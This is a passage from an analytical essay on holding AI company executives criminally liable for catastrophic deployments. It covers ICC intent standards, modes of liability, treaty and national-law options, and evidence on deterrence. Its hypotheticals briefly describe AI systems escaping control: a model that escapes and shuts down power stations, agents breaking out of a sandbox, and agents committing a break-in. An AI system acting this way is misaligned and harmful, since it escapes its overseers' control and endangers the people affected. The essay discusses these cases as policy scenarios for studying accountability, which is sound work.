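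Two years later, judges reviewing the case against another Congolese leader, Jean-Pierre Bemba, rejected that reading. They pointed out that the drafters had written "will occur" and could have written "may occur" if they had wanted to include mere possibilities. In their view, the defendant must know that the result is virtually certain. The judges at Lubanga's trial took the same approach in 2012, and the appeal judges also referred to virtual certainty in 2014. Coco calls this a strict standard that would be hard to meet in AI cases, because systems often behave in ways their users did not expect.

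The chief executive clearly does not meet the test. She knew of a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, so she had good reason to think that it would not happen. The result would be the same if the evaluators had put the chance at 1 in 10. Even someone playing Russian roulette would not meet the test, since the player who pulls the trigger knows that the gun will probably not fire.

The position might change if, after the model escaped, engineers told her that it was shutting down power stations one after another, that people were already dying and that she could stop it with a phone call. If she refused, she would know that further deaths were practically certain. Coco thinks that someone with a legal duty to stop a system could be guilty by omission if they deliberately let it continue. Refusing with that knowledge would probably satisfy the mental element in article 30, but the prosecutor would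 still have no crime in article 5 to charge.

Article 30 is only a default, so states could write a different standard into an AI crime. They could require knowledge that damage is substantially likely, as the ecocide proposal does. They could even make recklessness enough, though that would be a large change for a court that normally requires near certainty.

Coco considers two lower standards for AI-enabled crimes, negligence and strict liability. A negligence standard could cover developers who failed to foresee an obvious malfunction. The legal scholar Christine Carpenter has suggested strict liability for some "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks. Governments have kept negligence out of nearly all international criminal law, so they seem unlikely to accept either standard. It is also not obvious that a court for the world's worst crimes should imprison people who did not know they were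 doing anything dangerous.

### Forms of participation

A prosecutor also has to say how the defendant took part in the crime, which lawyers call the mode of liability. Most modes assume that a human committed the crime, which creates a problem when an AI system did the damage.

The simplest mode of liability is committing the crime oneself. Coco gives the example of a state hacker who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it will bomb hospitals. The hacker uses the system as a tool, as he might use a gun. Article 25 also covers people who commit a crime "through another person", and some scholars would apply this to AI. Coco objects that an AI system is not a person, but thinks the choice makes little practical difference, since the human would be guilty as a perpetrator either way.

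The other modes would be less useful against an AI company.

| Mode | What the prosecutor must show | Difficulty in an AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Joint commission, article 25(3)(a) | An essential contribution to a common plan that was virtually certain to lead to the crime | A plan to launch a product is not a plan to commit a crime |
| Aiding and abetting, article 25(3)(c) | Help given for the purpose of facilitating someone's crime | A supplier usually wants to make a sale, and there may be no human criminal to help |
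| Contributing to a group's crime, article 25(3)(d) | An intentional contribution, made to further the group's criminal activity or knowing that it intends the crime | There must be a group of people with a criminal purpose |
| Superior responsibility, article 28 | Failure to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates | An AI system is not a subordinate |

The group provision could apply to some suppliers. If a company kept maintaining an AI surveillance system after learning that a government was using it to round up an ethnic minority, its managers might be guilty even if they didn't share the government's aim. They would have to know what the government intended, so the provision would not cover a developer who was merely careless about its customers.

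The Yugoslavia tribunal used a broader doctrine, under which people who join a criminal plan are also liable for other crimes that were a foreseeable result of it. Some scholars would like to apply it to AI because it avoids the need to prove intent. Coco is unpersuaded because the ICC's statute does not mention the doctrine, the court's judges have avoided it, and it still requires someone to have committed the unplanned crime. If an autonomous system did everything and no person had a guilty mind, no one has committed a crime for which others could share liability.

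#### Superior responsibility

Article 28 punishes people for failing to control others, so it seems at first to suit senior executives. A military commander is liable if he "should have known" about his troops' crimes. A civilian superior, such as a chief executive, must have known or have "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" that subordinates were committing crimes or about to. Conscious disregard is fairly close to recklessness, and it would describe an executive who ignored repeated reports from her safety team.

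But the article applies only to crimes committed by subordinates. Coco agrees with scholars who say that a weapon or an algorithm cannot be a subordinate, since controlling a tool is different from commanding a person. An executive could be liable under the article if her staff used a model to commit war crimes and she did nothing, but not merely because the model ran out of control.

Even in ordinary cases, superior responsibility is hard to prove against someone far from the events. The court convicted Bemba in 2016 over murders and rapes by his troops in the Central African Republic. In 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how difficult it was for him to investigate his troops from another country.

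Coco raises the possibility of making superior responsibility a separate offence of failing to take feasible precautions. The offence could cover superiors in charge of AI systems as well as people, because the prosecution would not need to find a guilty subordinate. It would closely resemble the national endangerment offences already discussed, and would require a substantial change in the law.

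### Adding a new crime

Article 121 lets any member propose an amendment. If members cannot reach a consensus, two-thirds of them, currently 84 of 125, must vote for it. Most amendments apply to every member once seven-eighths have ratified them. But amendments to the articles that list and define the crimes bind only the members that accept them, starting for each member a year after that member ratifies.

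The court also may not try a crime covered by such an amendment if it was committed by a national of a member that has not accepted the amendment, or on that member's territory. A government could therefore vote to add an AI crime to the statute, never ratify the change, and prevent the court from trying its own country's executives for that crime. Ratification tends to be slow. In December 2017 members made using biological weapons a war crime, and nine years later only 30 of them had ratified the change. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which all have significant AI industries, have not ratified any amendment to the statute.

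Article 121 does not mention countries outside the court. If Poland accepted an AI crime and a reckless American deployment killed people there, the wording seems to let the court try the American, although it could not try a British executive if Britain had not accepted the crime. Treating non-members more harshly than members would be very odd. When members added new weapons crimes in 2010 and 2017, they recorded their understanding that states outside the court have the same protection as members that have not accepted the new crimes.

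#### The aggression amendments

Members listed aggression as a crime in 1998 but could not agree on a definition until 2010, and the court could not try anyone for it until July 2018. Article 15 *bis* of the court's statute protects non-members by excluding aggression committed by their nationals or on their territory. Members can also opt out of the court's jurisdiction over aggression. Only a referral by the Security Council, under article 15 *ter*, removes these limits.

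Ukraine, for example, has accepted the aggression amendments, but the ICC still cannot try Russian leaders for invading it, because Russia is not a member and can veto a referral. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to set up a separate tribunal instead. A month later the ICC's members held a special session on whether to relax the rules but put off the decision.

The choice of rule would matter a great deal for AI, as these hypothetical cases show. In each, a new AI crime has been added to the court's statute, Poland has accepted it, and the deaths happened there.

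| Defendant | Under article 121 alone | Under rules like those for aggression |
|---|---|---|
| American or Chinese executive | Arguably yes | No |
| British executive, if Britain has not accepted the crime | No | No |
| French executive, if France has accepted the crime | Yes | Yes, unless France has opted out |
| Any of them, after a Security Council referral | Yes for the French executive, disputed for the others | Yes |

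States negotiating an AI crime would probably face heavy pressure to copy the aggression rules. If they did, the crime would cover developers in a few European countries and leave out the companies that make most of the strongest models.

### US opposition to the court

The United States objects to the kind of jurisdiction that an AI case would need. In July 2026 its secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign against the court and promised to press its members to leave. Quell reports that an American official telephoned Chad's foreign minister on 23 July and asked him to reconsider his country's membership. Chad announced its departure four days later. *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 22 September President Trump called on every member to withdraw. Nauru gave notice of withdrawal the next day.

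The Express Tribune's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) lists Chad, Venezuela, Nauru and Tajikistan among the countries that have left the court after US pressure. The other three departures have a different history, as the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had already accused the court of selective justice in 2025.

On 9 October the US Treasury sanctioned the court itself, after previously sanctioning more than a dozen people. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) notes that the government cited the court's jurisdiction over crimes by Americans abroad. The sanctions freeze the court's American assets and restrict its dealings with Americans. According to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), a licence allows activities needed to keep the court running for 180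 days, until early April 2027. Rubio said that Trump would "never allow the International Criminal Court to prosecute Americans".

The sanctions could also make it harder to gather evidence. Most witnesses to a reckless deployment by an American company would be American, and some might worry that helping the prosecutor would break the law. They might have a defence, since in July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the earlier sanctions against two American human rights advocates who had worked with the court. Three ICC judges are suing over the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

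The court also lacks an elected chief prosecutor. Its members removed the last one in July 2026 over allegations of sexual misconduct, as ABC News' *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* (2026) reports. They do not plan to elect a successor until December 2027, according to the International Criminal Court's *Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties launches procedure for the election* (2026). The new prosecutor may not share the old office's interest in cyber and environmental cases. This is a very bad time for a government to propose an ambitious new crime, and the court's disarray helps any government that wants to protect its AI companies.

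Supporters can reply that political conditions change faster than treaties, and that an amendment might not take effect until the 2030s even if members began negotiating it now. This is a reasonable argument for starting work on a definition, but an amendment that slow would not help with catastrophic AI risks expected within the next few years.

### A separate treaty

States could instead write a treaty that requires them to make reckless deployment a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspects found on their territory. They could model it on the 1984 UN Convention against Torture, which requires a country where a suspected torturer is present to either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. This duty applies even if the torture happened elsewhere and neither the suspect nor the victims were that country's citizens.

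The duty to prosecute or extradite can have an effect, though slowly. Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, lived in Senegal for years after victims accused him of torture. Belgium sued Senegal, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled that Senegal had to prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016, more than 25 years after he lost power.

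An AI treaty along these lines would have several advantages over an ICC amendment. A few willing countries could begin without waiting for the 84 votes an amendment needs. They could choose recklessness as the standard, and their own courts could apply ordinary rules on complicity and omissions and could also convict companies. The United States and China both joined the torture convention but stayed out of the ICC, so their hostility to an international court does not rule out their joining an AI treaty.

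Governments would have more reason to reject an AI treaty than the torture convention. They could sign the torture convention without admitting that anyone in their country was a torturer, whereas an AI treaty would be aimed at a few well-known companies, most of them American or Chinese. If the United States and China stayed out, the treaty would mainly threaten executives who travelled abroad. If they joined, they would probably insist on trying their own nationals. A country would only have to submit the case to its prosecutors, so it would have complied even if they honestly decided that the evidence was too weak.

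Such a treaty would need to do more than require members to prosecute "reckless deployment", because they could define it very differently. A Polish court might treat a 1 in 1,000 risk as criminal while a French court might not. A short list of forbidden conduct would be easier to apply consistently and probably easier to negotiate.

### National laws with foreign reach

Poland might not need a treaty. International law has long allowed a state to try a foreigner whose carelessness abroad kills people on its territory. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch and convicted him of involuntary manslaughter. France protested, but the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that Turkey had not broken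 international law. It treated the Turkish ship like Turkish territory, so the effects of the officer's negligence counted as occurring in Turkey.

A later treaty changed the rule for collisions at sea, but the broader principle still applies. Polish prosecutors could charge the Californian chief executive over deaths in Poland under ordinary homicide law. They would not have to prove that there was a policy of attacking civilians or that she was virtually certain people would die.

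Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so Polish prosecutors would be more likely to get an executive extradited from the United States for homicide than for a new AI offence. Every American state punishes some form of reckless killing, but a special Polish offence of endangering the public with AI might have no American equivalent. Her lawyers could still argue that the conduct was not reckless under American law, and the US secretary of state makes the final decision on whether to surrender her. A Chinese executive would be safer at home, because China does not extradite its own citizens.

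With national prosecutions, there is also no single authority to decide which country tries the case. If the blackout had spread from Poland to Germany and Lithuania, all three countries could have charged the same person, applying different legal tests to the same decision. The European Union has rules against trying someone twice for the same acts, but no general rule prevents a country outside it from holding another trial. A treaty could give priority to the country with the most deaths, or to the developer's own country if it opened a genuine prosecution within a fixed time.

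## Would the threat of prosecution change decisions?

Jailing a chief executive after 10,000 people have died saves lives only if the prospect of prison makes other executives more careful. Economists usually analyse deterrence with a model that Gary Becker published in 1968, in which someone considering a crime compares the gain with the expected punishment. The expected punishment is the probability of being punished multiplied by the severity.

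### The arithmetic

Suppose a chief executive is deciding whether to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster happens, there is a 10% chance that investigators trace the decision to her, a 50% chance that prosecutors then charge her and a 40% chance that a jury convicts. Her chance of conviction after a disaster is therefore 2%. If the sentence is 20 years, her expected punishment is 1% × 2% × 20 years, or about a day and a half in prison.

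Now suppose an endangerment offence makes it a crime to release the model without certain safeguards, whether or not anything goes wrong. If she has a 10% chance of getting a three-year sentence, her expected punishment is about 110 days. That is 75 times as much, although the sentence is less than a sixth as long.

A day and a half in prison would outweigh a $20 million gain from the release only if she dreaded each day as much as losing nearly $14 million. With the endangerment offence, the figure falls to about $180,000 a day, and many rich people would probably pay that to stay out of prison.

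The two offences also give her different reasons to take precautions. Suppose a fix would delay the release by two weeks but cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%, and she would commit the endangerment offence by releasing without it.

| Offence | Expected prison time without the fix | With the fix | Saved by installing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing the disaster | 1.5 days | 0.15 days | 1.3 days |
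| Releasing without the fix | 110 days | None | 110 days |

Deterrence depends on what she believes, not on the true odds. If she thinks the chance of disaster is only 1 in 10,000, her expected punishment for causing one falls to about 21 minutes. A result offence therefore has the least effect on overconfident people, who may be the most dangerous. Under the endangerment offence, her expected punishment stays at 110 days however safe she thinks the model is.

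### What the model leaves out

Prison is only part of what a defendant loses. The criminologist Daniel Nagin points out in *Deterrence*, a review of the research, that the "informal" consequences of a crime, such as losing a job and the disapproval of friends and family, may far exceed the official punishment. An arrest alone can bring these on. In the example, she is two and a half times as likely to be charged over a disaster as to be convicted, so a model that counts only prison sentences understates what she has to fear.

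A prosecution is also long and expensive. Robert Kaluza, the BP supervisor acquitted over the Deepwater Horizon spill, spent more than three years under indictment. Companies often pay their executives' legal bills, but the executives still lose the time.

In the model, one year in prison is a twentieth as bad as 20 years. For an executive who has never been in trouble with the police, the first few months may be much worse than this implies, because by then she would have lost her job and her reputation. This is another reason to prefer a short sentence she thinks is likely over a long one she thinks will never happen.

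Deterrence is also weaker than the model suggests because an executive may expect to have retired before anything goes wrong. China has tried to deal with this at its state-owned companies by holding executives accountable for life for serious misjudgments and misconduct. *Executive Accountability Systems and the Environmental Violations of State-Owned Enterprises in China* (2025) argues that this should discourage pollution because executives can still be punished after they leave office. A similar rule for AI would need long-lasting records of who approved what.

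### Certainty and severity

Research on ordinary crime suggests that the likelihood of punishment affects behaviour more than the length of the sentence, whereas in the simple model doubling either has the same effect. Tyler's (2024) literature review ranks the likelihood of punishment as the most important influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin concludes more specifically that the likelihood of being caught matters more than what happens afterwards.

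He relies particularly on five studies of the threat of prison. Two found that it worked:

- David Weisburd and colleagues ran a randomised trial with people who had not paid court-ordered fines. The imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay.
- Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could mean 25 years to life. They compared people who had two strikes with similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of something less. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two strikes.

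The other three found no convincing effect. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, did not noticeably reduce homicides. In Florida, offending hardly changed when young people turned 18 and faced adult courts. A national survey of young men found that reaching the age of majority raised their estimate of the chance of being jailed for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but did not clearly change how much crime they reported committing.

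Nagin infers that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence, while a short sentence can deter if people expect to serve it. The trial with unpaid fines shows that certainty deters only when some unpleasant consequence follows. Cambridge Blog's *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025) criticises researchers for studying certainty in isolation, because its effect depends on the severity and speed of the punishment.

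These findings apply only loosely to AI. A chief executive is older than most of the people in these studies, has more to lose and can ask a lawyer how likely a conviction is. That could make her easier to deter. But a good lawyer would also tell her how rarely prosecutors convict senior people after industrial disasters. The findings support increasing the chance of detection, through incident reports and inspections, more than they support raising the maximum sentence from 20 years to life.

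### Research on corporate crime

Studies of companies and their managers are more relevant, but their results are weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) found 265 eligible studies of laws, punishments, inspections and other official measures, and combined comparable results into 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

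Across the 11 results in the largest group on punishment aimed at individual offending, the average correlation between punishment and lower offending was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.14. This is consistent with no effect, a modest deterrent effect or a slight increase in offending. There was not enough evidence to calculate an average effect of new laws on individuals.

Combinations of measures did better, with small but significant effects on both individuals and companies (correlations of about 0.1). The evidence on regulation was inconsistent. Eight comparisons between groups of companies showed a large deterrent effect on average, but 18 correlational results showed none. Studies with weaker designs also tended to report more deterrence, which is a reason to distrust the favourable results.

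*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later meta-analysis by largely the same team, used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single strategy that significantly deterred companies, and again it did not do so consistently. Schell-Busey and colleagues compare the approach they favour to John Braithwaite's, in which persuasion comes before punishment.

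These studies are weak evidence on whether the threat of prison deters executives. Many of the punishments were fines on companies, some studies asked people what they would do in an imaginary case, and hardly any executive in the period faced a serious chance of jail. The research does suggest that a new AI offence would work better alongside an active regulator than by itself.

### South Korea's experiment with chief executives

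South Korea has gone further than most countries in threatening senior managers with prison. Under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which took effect in January 2022, a chief executive whose neglect of safety duties leads to a worker's death faces at least a year in prison or a fine. The law's stated purpose is to prevent serious accidents (KLRI, *Serious Accidents Punishment Act*, official translation, 2021).

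After more than three years, parliament's research service, NARS, concluded that the law had not met its goals. Its director, Lee Gwanhu, said that deaths had fallen significantly only at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. It is hard to credit that decline to the law, which did not cover workplaces of that size until January 2024.

The threat of prison had proved rather weak. Of 1,252 cases, 917 were still unresolved. Courts suspended 85.7% of prison sentences, more than twice the rate for criminal cases in general, and acquitted 10.7% of defendants, more than three times the general rate. The pattern continued in the first half of 2026, when convictions of 39 executives and managers became final. Only one went straight to prison, and 36 received suspended sentences, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures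 flag contractor safety risks* (2026).

The best-known exception is Park Soon-kwan, chief executive of the battery maker Aricell, where a fire killed 23 workers in 2024. A district court sentenced him to 15 years in prison, the heaviest sentence under the Act. An appeal court cut it to four years, which the Supreme Court upheld in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean top court finalizes 4-year sentence for battery maker CEO* (2026).

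More recent death figures look better. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) gives 510 deaths in the first nine months of 2022, 457 in the same months of 2025 and 366 in the same months of 2026. But the law had been in force for four years before the sharp fall, and the report attributes the improvement to stricter inspections and better safety measures.

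Two other trends make the law's effect hard to isolate. The rate of fatal accidents had already fallen from 15.6 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.3 in 2021 (Kang 2022, *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*). Construction, which accounts for many of the deaths, also slumped. The number of new building projects fell by about 24% in 2023 and another 6% in 2024, according to Bizhankook, a Korean business news site. Having fewer people on building sites would have reduced deaths even without the law.

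The Korean experience suggests that a new AI crime may not change behaviour just by becoming law. Korean prosecutors had hundreds of deaths to work with each year, from familiar causes such as falls and machinery, and still left most cases unresolved. Prosecutors enforcing an AI law would have far fewer cases and much harder technical evidence. But executives at a handful of closely watched AI companies would all notice if one of them went to prison, while the manager of a small Korean building firm might not notice if another manager did.

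### Australian safety laws and American accounts

Most Australian states and territories have industrial manslaughter laws, which apply when a worker dies. Beech explains in *NEXT* that Australia also has older offences of exposing someone to a risk. The most serious, Category 1, resembles the endangerment offence in the arithmetic above. But NSW Parliament's *Industrial manslaughter laws* counts only four successful Category 1 prosecutions in New South Wales since 2012, all against companies. An endangerment offence can cover more decisions than a result offence, but the chance of conviction will not reach the example's 10% unless someone looks for violations.

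Better enforcement seems to reduce workplace injuries. Most Australian states adopted standard safety laws in 2012 and 2013 and enforced them more actively, while two states did not adopt them then. *Do standardised workplace health and safety laws* compares changes in workers' compensation between the two groups and finds that workers under the new laws became less likely to receive it. This was probably mainly because fewer workers were injured, though employers may also have discouraged claims.

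American evidence on inspections supports the same conclusion. The US safety agency used to target workplaces for inspection if their injury rates were above a cutoff. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below, which should otherwise have been similar. Inspections reduced the rate of injuries serious enough to keep people off work or restrict the work they could do.

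The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is closer to what some people want for AI. Under the Act, American chief executives face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false accounts. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that companies manipulated their profits less through accounting estimates after the Act, but more through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to reach a profit target. This second kind of manipulation is harder to detect and usually legal.

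The Act also changed the rules for auditors and boards, so the results, good and bad, cannot be attributed to the certificates alone. They still suggest that if an AI law punished executives for releasing untested models but did not cover internal use, some companies would probably test more, while others would keep their riskiest models for internal use.

### Human extinction

A law against causing human extinction would not deter anyone through the threat of punishment, because nobody would be left to hold the trial. Even if deploying an AI had a 50% chance of causing extinction, the expected prison sentence under that law would be zero.

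An executive who risks everyone's life also risks her own. If she has 40 years left and accepts a 1% chance of extinction, she gives up about 146 days of life on average. The threat of prison could still affect a close decision even if she is willing to take that risk, because the 110 days expected under the endangerment offence would nearly double her expected loss from going ahead.

The threat of prison may deter her even where the fear of death does not. Suppose she believes that if she holds back, a rival will release an equally dangerous model. Holding back would not improve her chances of survival, but it would keep her out of prison, so she would have a reason to stop that doesn't depend on what the rival does. If the rival is subject to the same law, it has that reason too.

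The threat of prosecution might not deter someone who expects advanced AI to make her immortal, or who is certain that her company must win to save the world. Few people are likely to be that certain, but they may be more common among the leaders of AI companies than elsewhere.

#### Weil's answer in civil law

Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents, which would make companies pay for the risk of extinction in advance, since no court could collect damages afterward. Juries would set the amount after hearing experts from both sides, he explains in the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

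In one of Weil's examples, a system could kill a million people, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or wipe out humanity, with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. With about eight billion people alive, the first risk amounts to 100 deaths on average and the second to 8,000. At $10 million a life, a figure that American regulators use, the two come to $81 billion. Weil believes that current insurance policies tend to cover no more than around $10 billion, so even the charge for the risk could be more than many developers can pay.

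He doesn't think juries need to estimate the risk accurately. Companies will still expect to pay roughly the right amount if the awards that are too high balance out those that are too low.

#### Whether criminal law can do the same

Criminal law can punish people for what might have happened. In England, a judge assessing how serious an offence was must consider the harm it "might foreseeably have caused". If executives were convicted over a break-in by their AI agents, a judge could give a longer sentence because the agents had nearly reached a hospital.

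But a prison sentence cannot increase in proportion to the danger, as damages can. An executive cannot serve 8,000 sentences for 8,000 expected deaths, and the offence sets a maximum anyway. Weil's tolerance of errors in damages is also harder to justify for prison sentences. One company's overpayment and another's underpayment may average out, but an executive who wrongly serves ten years gains nothing when another is wrongly acquitted. Prosecutors would also have to prove the danger beyond reasonable doubt, whereas Weil's juries could choose between the estimates of rival experts.

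Criminal law has an advantage over civil liability when no smaller failure comes before the catastrophe. A civil claim for damages requires someone who has suffered harm, so if a model harms no one until it causes extinction, the court in Weil's proposal would never hear a case. An endangerment offence could apply as soon as the company ran the model without a required safeguard, provided that a regulator found out.

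### Silence, flight and the wrong people in charge

The threat of prosecution can also lead people to hide dangerous incidents. An engineer who finds that AI agents have escaped from a sandbox may be the person prosecutors would charge for the escape. If outsiders are unlikely to notice it, reporting it could put her at greater legal risk than staying silent.

Denmark had a similar problem in aviation, where air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes could face punishment and bad publicity. In 2001 it introduced confidential reporting with protection from penalties. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Many were presumably about minor events, but a regulator can still learn a lot more from the larger number.

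Lawmakers could protect people who report AI incidents promptly. But a reckless executive might take the risk, wait to see what happened, and then report it to escape prosecution. The US aviation authority deals with this by waiving penalties only for inadvertent, non-criminal violations that people report within ten days. An AI law could similarly protect the engineer who reported the escape without protecting the executive who ordered the test to run in a broken sandbox.

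Fear of prosecution can lead companies to keep too many records as well as too few. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* quotes a complaint that staff at Korean workplaces now spend their time on records that will protect the chief executive. Critics there say companies care more about avoiding liability than about safety. AI evaluators could likewise write long reports that mention every danger without making any of them stand out. An executive could then claim that her staff had been thorough and that she had reasonably missed the warning.

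Companies might also move to avoid prosecution. A developer cannot easily escape the homicide laws of the places where its victims live, but whether an endangerment offence applies usually depends more on where the dangerous conduct happened. A company could easily move a few senior people, but moving thousands of researchers and several data centres is expensive, so companies would probably be more likely to leave a single American state than the United States as a whole.

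Businesses sometimes respond by changing whom they employ rather than leaving. After South Korea extended companies' safety obligations to contract workers, affected workplaces cut the number of such workers by 18.1%. The companies also spent more on safety, and safety improved. Avoidance can therefore occur alongside better precautions, so evidence of avoidance doesn't prove that a law has failed.

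Perhaps the worst side effect would be to deter people who take the danger seriously from safety jobs. Suppose a company has two candidates for head of safety, a job with the power to stop a release. One thinks the company's models are dangerous, and the other thinks the danger is science fiction. The first is more likely to turn down a job that could lead to prison, and she has particular reason to worry about a recklessness offence because she is aware of the risk. If she turns it down, the company loses the candidate more likely to stop a dangerous release.

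There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Legislators could reduce the danger by giving a defence to anyone who formally objected, and by basing the offence on clear duties, so that careful people know how to stay within the law. A candidate who thinks no available safeguard is good enough might still refuse the job, but she might refuse it even without the threat of prosecution.

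### Tsetis's experience

Tsetis, who co-founded the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol and led it for almost a decade, gives the opposite account of how personal liability affects a manager. He writes that being legally responsible for any harm kept him awake at night, and that this "was a good thing."

He says liability made him worry about dangers missing from the safety checklist. By his account, he pushed his teams to look for risks before they became problems, made sure bad news reached him before anyone could soften it, and was willing to slow down or refuse when money was at stake. He also thinks liability helped the business because customers trusted it more.

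Tsetis's point about bad news matters most for AI. Executives have a reason to want candid reports if they are liable for dangers they should have discovered, but a reason to stay ignorant if they are liable only for dangers they knew about. Tsetis seems to have worked under a rule like the first, since American food and drug law covers supplements and includes the responsible corporate officer doctrine. An offence of pure recklessness would be closer to the second, so it might not have the effect he describes.

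His account is still one successful founder's memory of his own good conduct. Stewart Parnell, whose contaminated peanuts killed nine people, was subject to the same body of law but told his staff to ship the product. Supplements are also easier to test than frontier AI, and a company can recall a bad batch. Tsetis also has a financial interest because he invests in AI companies. He would lose money if liability hurt those companies, but he could gain if it made the public trust them.

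He would not punish every failure, and he says it is not for him to decide whether liability should be civil or criminal. His experience therefore supports making liability personal, but does little to show that it must include prison.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Counting catastrophes will not show whether the threat of prosecution changes decisions. Suppose each release had a 1% chance of disaster and a new law cut it to 0.5%. To detect that difference by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to observe more than 4,600 releases with the law and as many without it, and about 70 of those releases would end in disaster.

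Researchers would have to study companies' decisions, such as how often they delay a release, install a recommended fix or stop a test after a warning, and compare them before and after a law takes effect. They could also compare Italy, which has a new offence, with the rest of the European Union, though mainly for high-risk products rather than frontier models. If several American states passed laws at different times, researchers could compare developers affected early with those affected later, although a company that sells everywhere may change its behaviour everywhere at once.

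If a law applied only to models above a certain size, researchers could compare developers on either side of the cutoff, much as Li and Singleton compared workplaces. There may be too few frontier developers for firm conclusions, and some would deliberately build models just below the limit. Doing so would itself show that they thought the law was worth avoiding.

The number of reported incidents would be a poor measure by itself, because it could fall if companies became safer or if employees stopped reporting. Auditors could distinguish the two by checking a random sample of system logs for unreported incidents. If the logs showed fewer escapes and a larger share of them had been reported, the law would probably be working. If reports fell while escapes in the logs stayed the same, the law would be discouraging employees from reporting.

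An experiment could also separate the effect of prison from that of other personal penalties. Researchers could give managers at AI companies the same realistic release decision and randomly tell some that they might face prison, others that they might lose their bonuses, and others that only the company would be punished. They could also vary the likelihood and severity of the punishment. Managers might behave differently in a real launch, but if the threat of prison affected their decisions no more than the threat of a lost bonus, the case for criminal liability as a deterrent would be considerably weaker.
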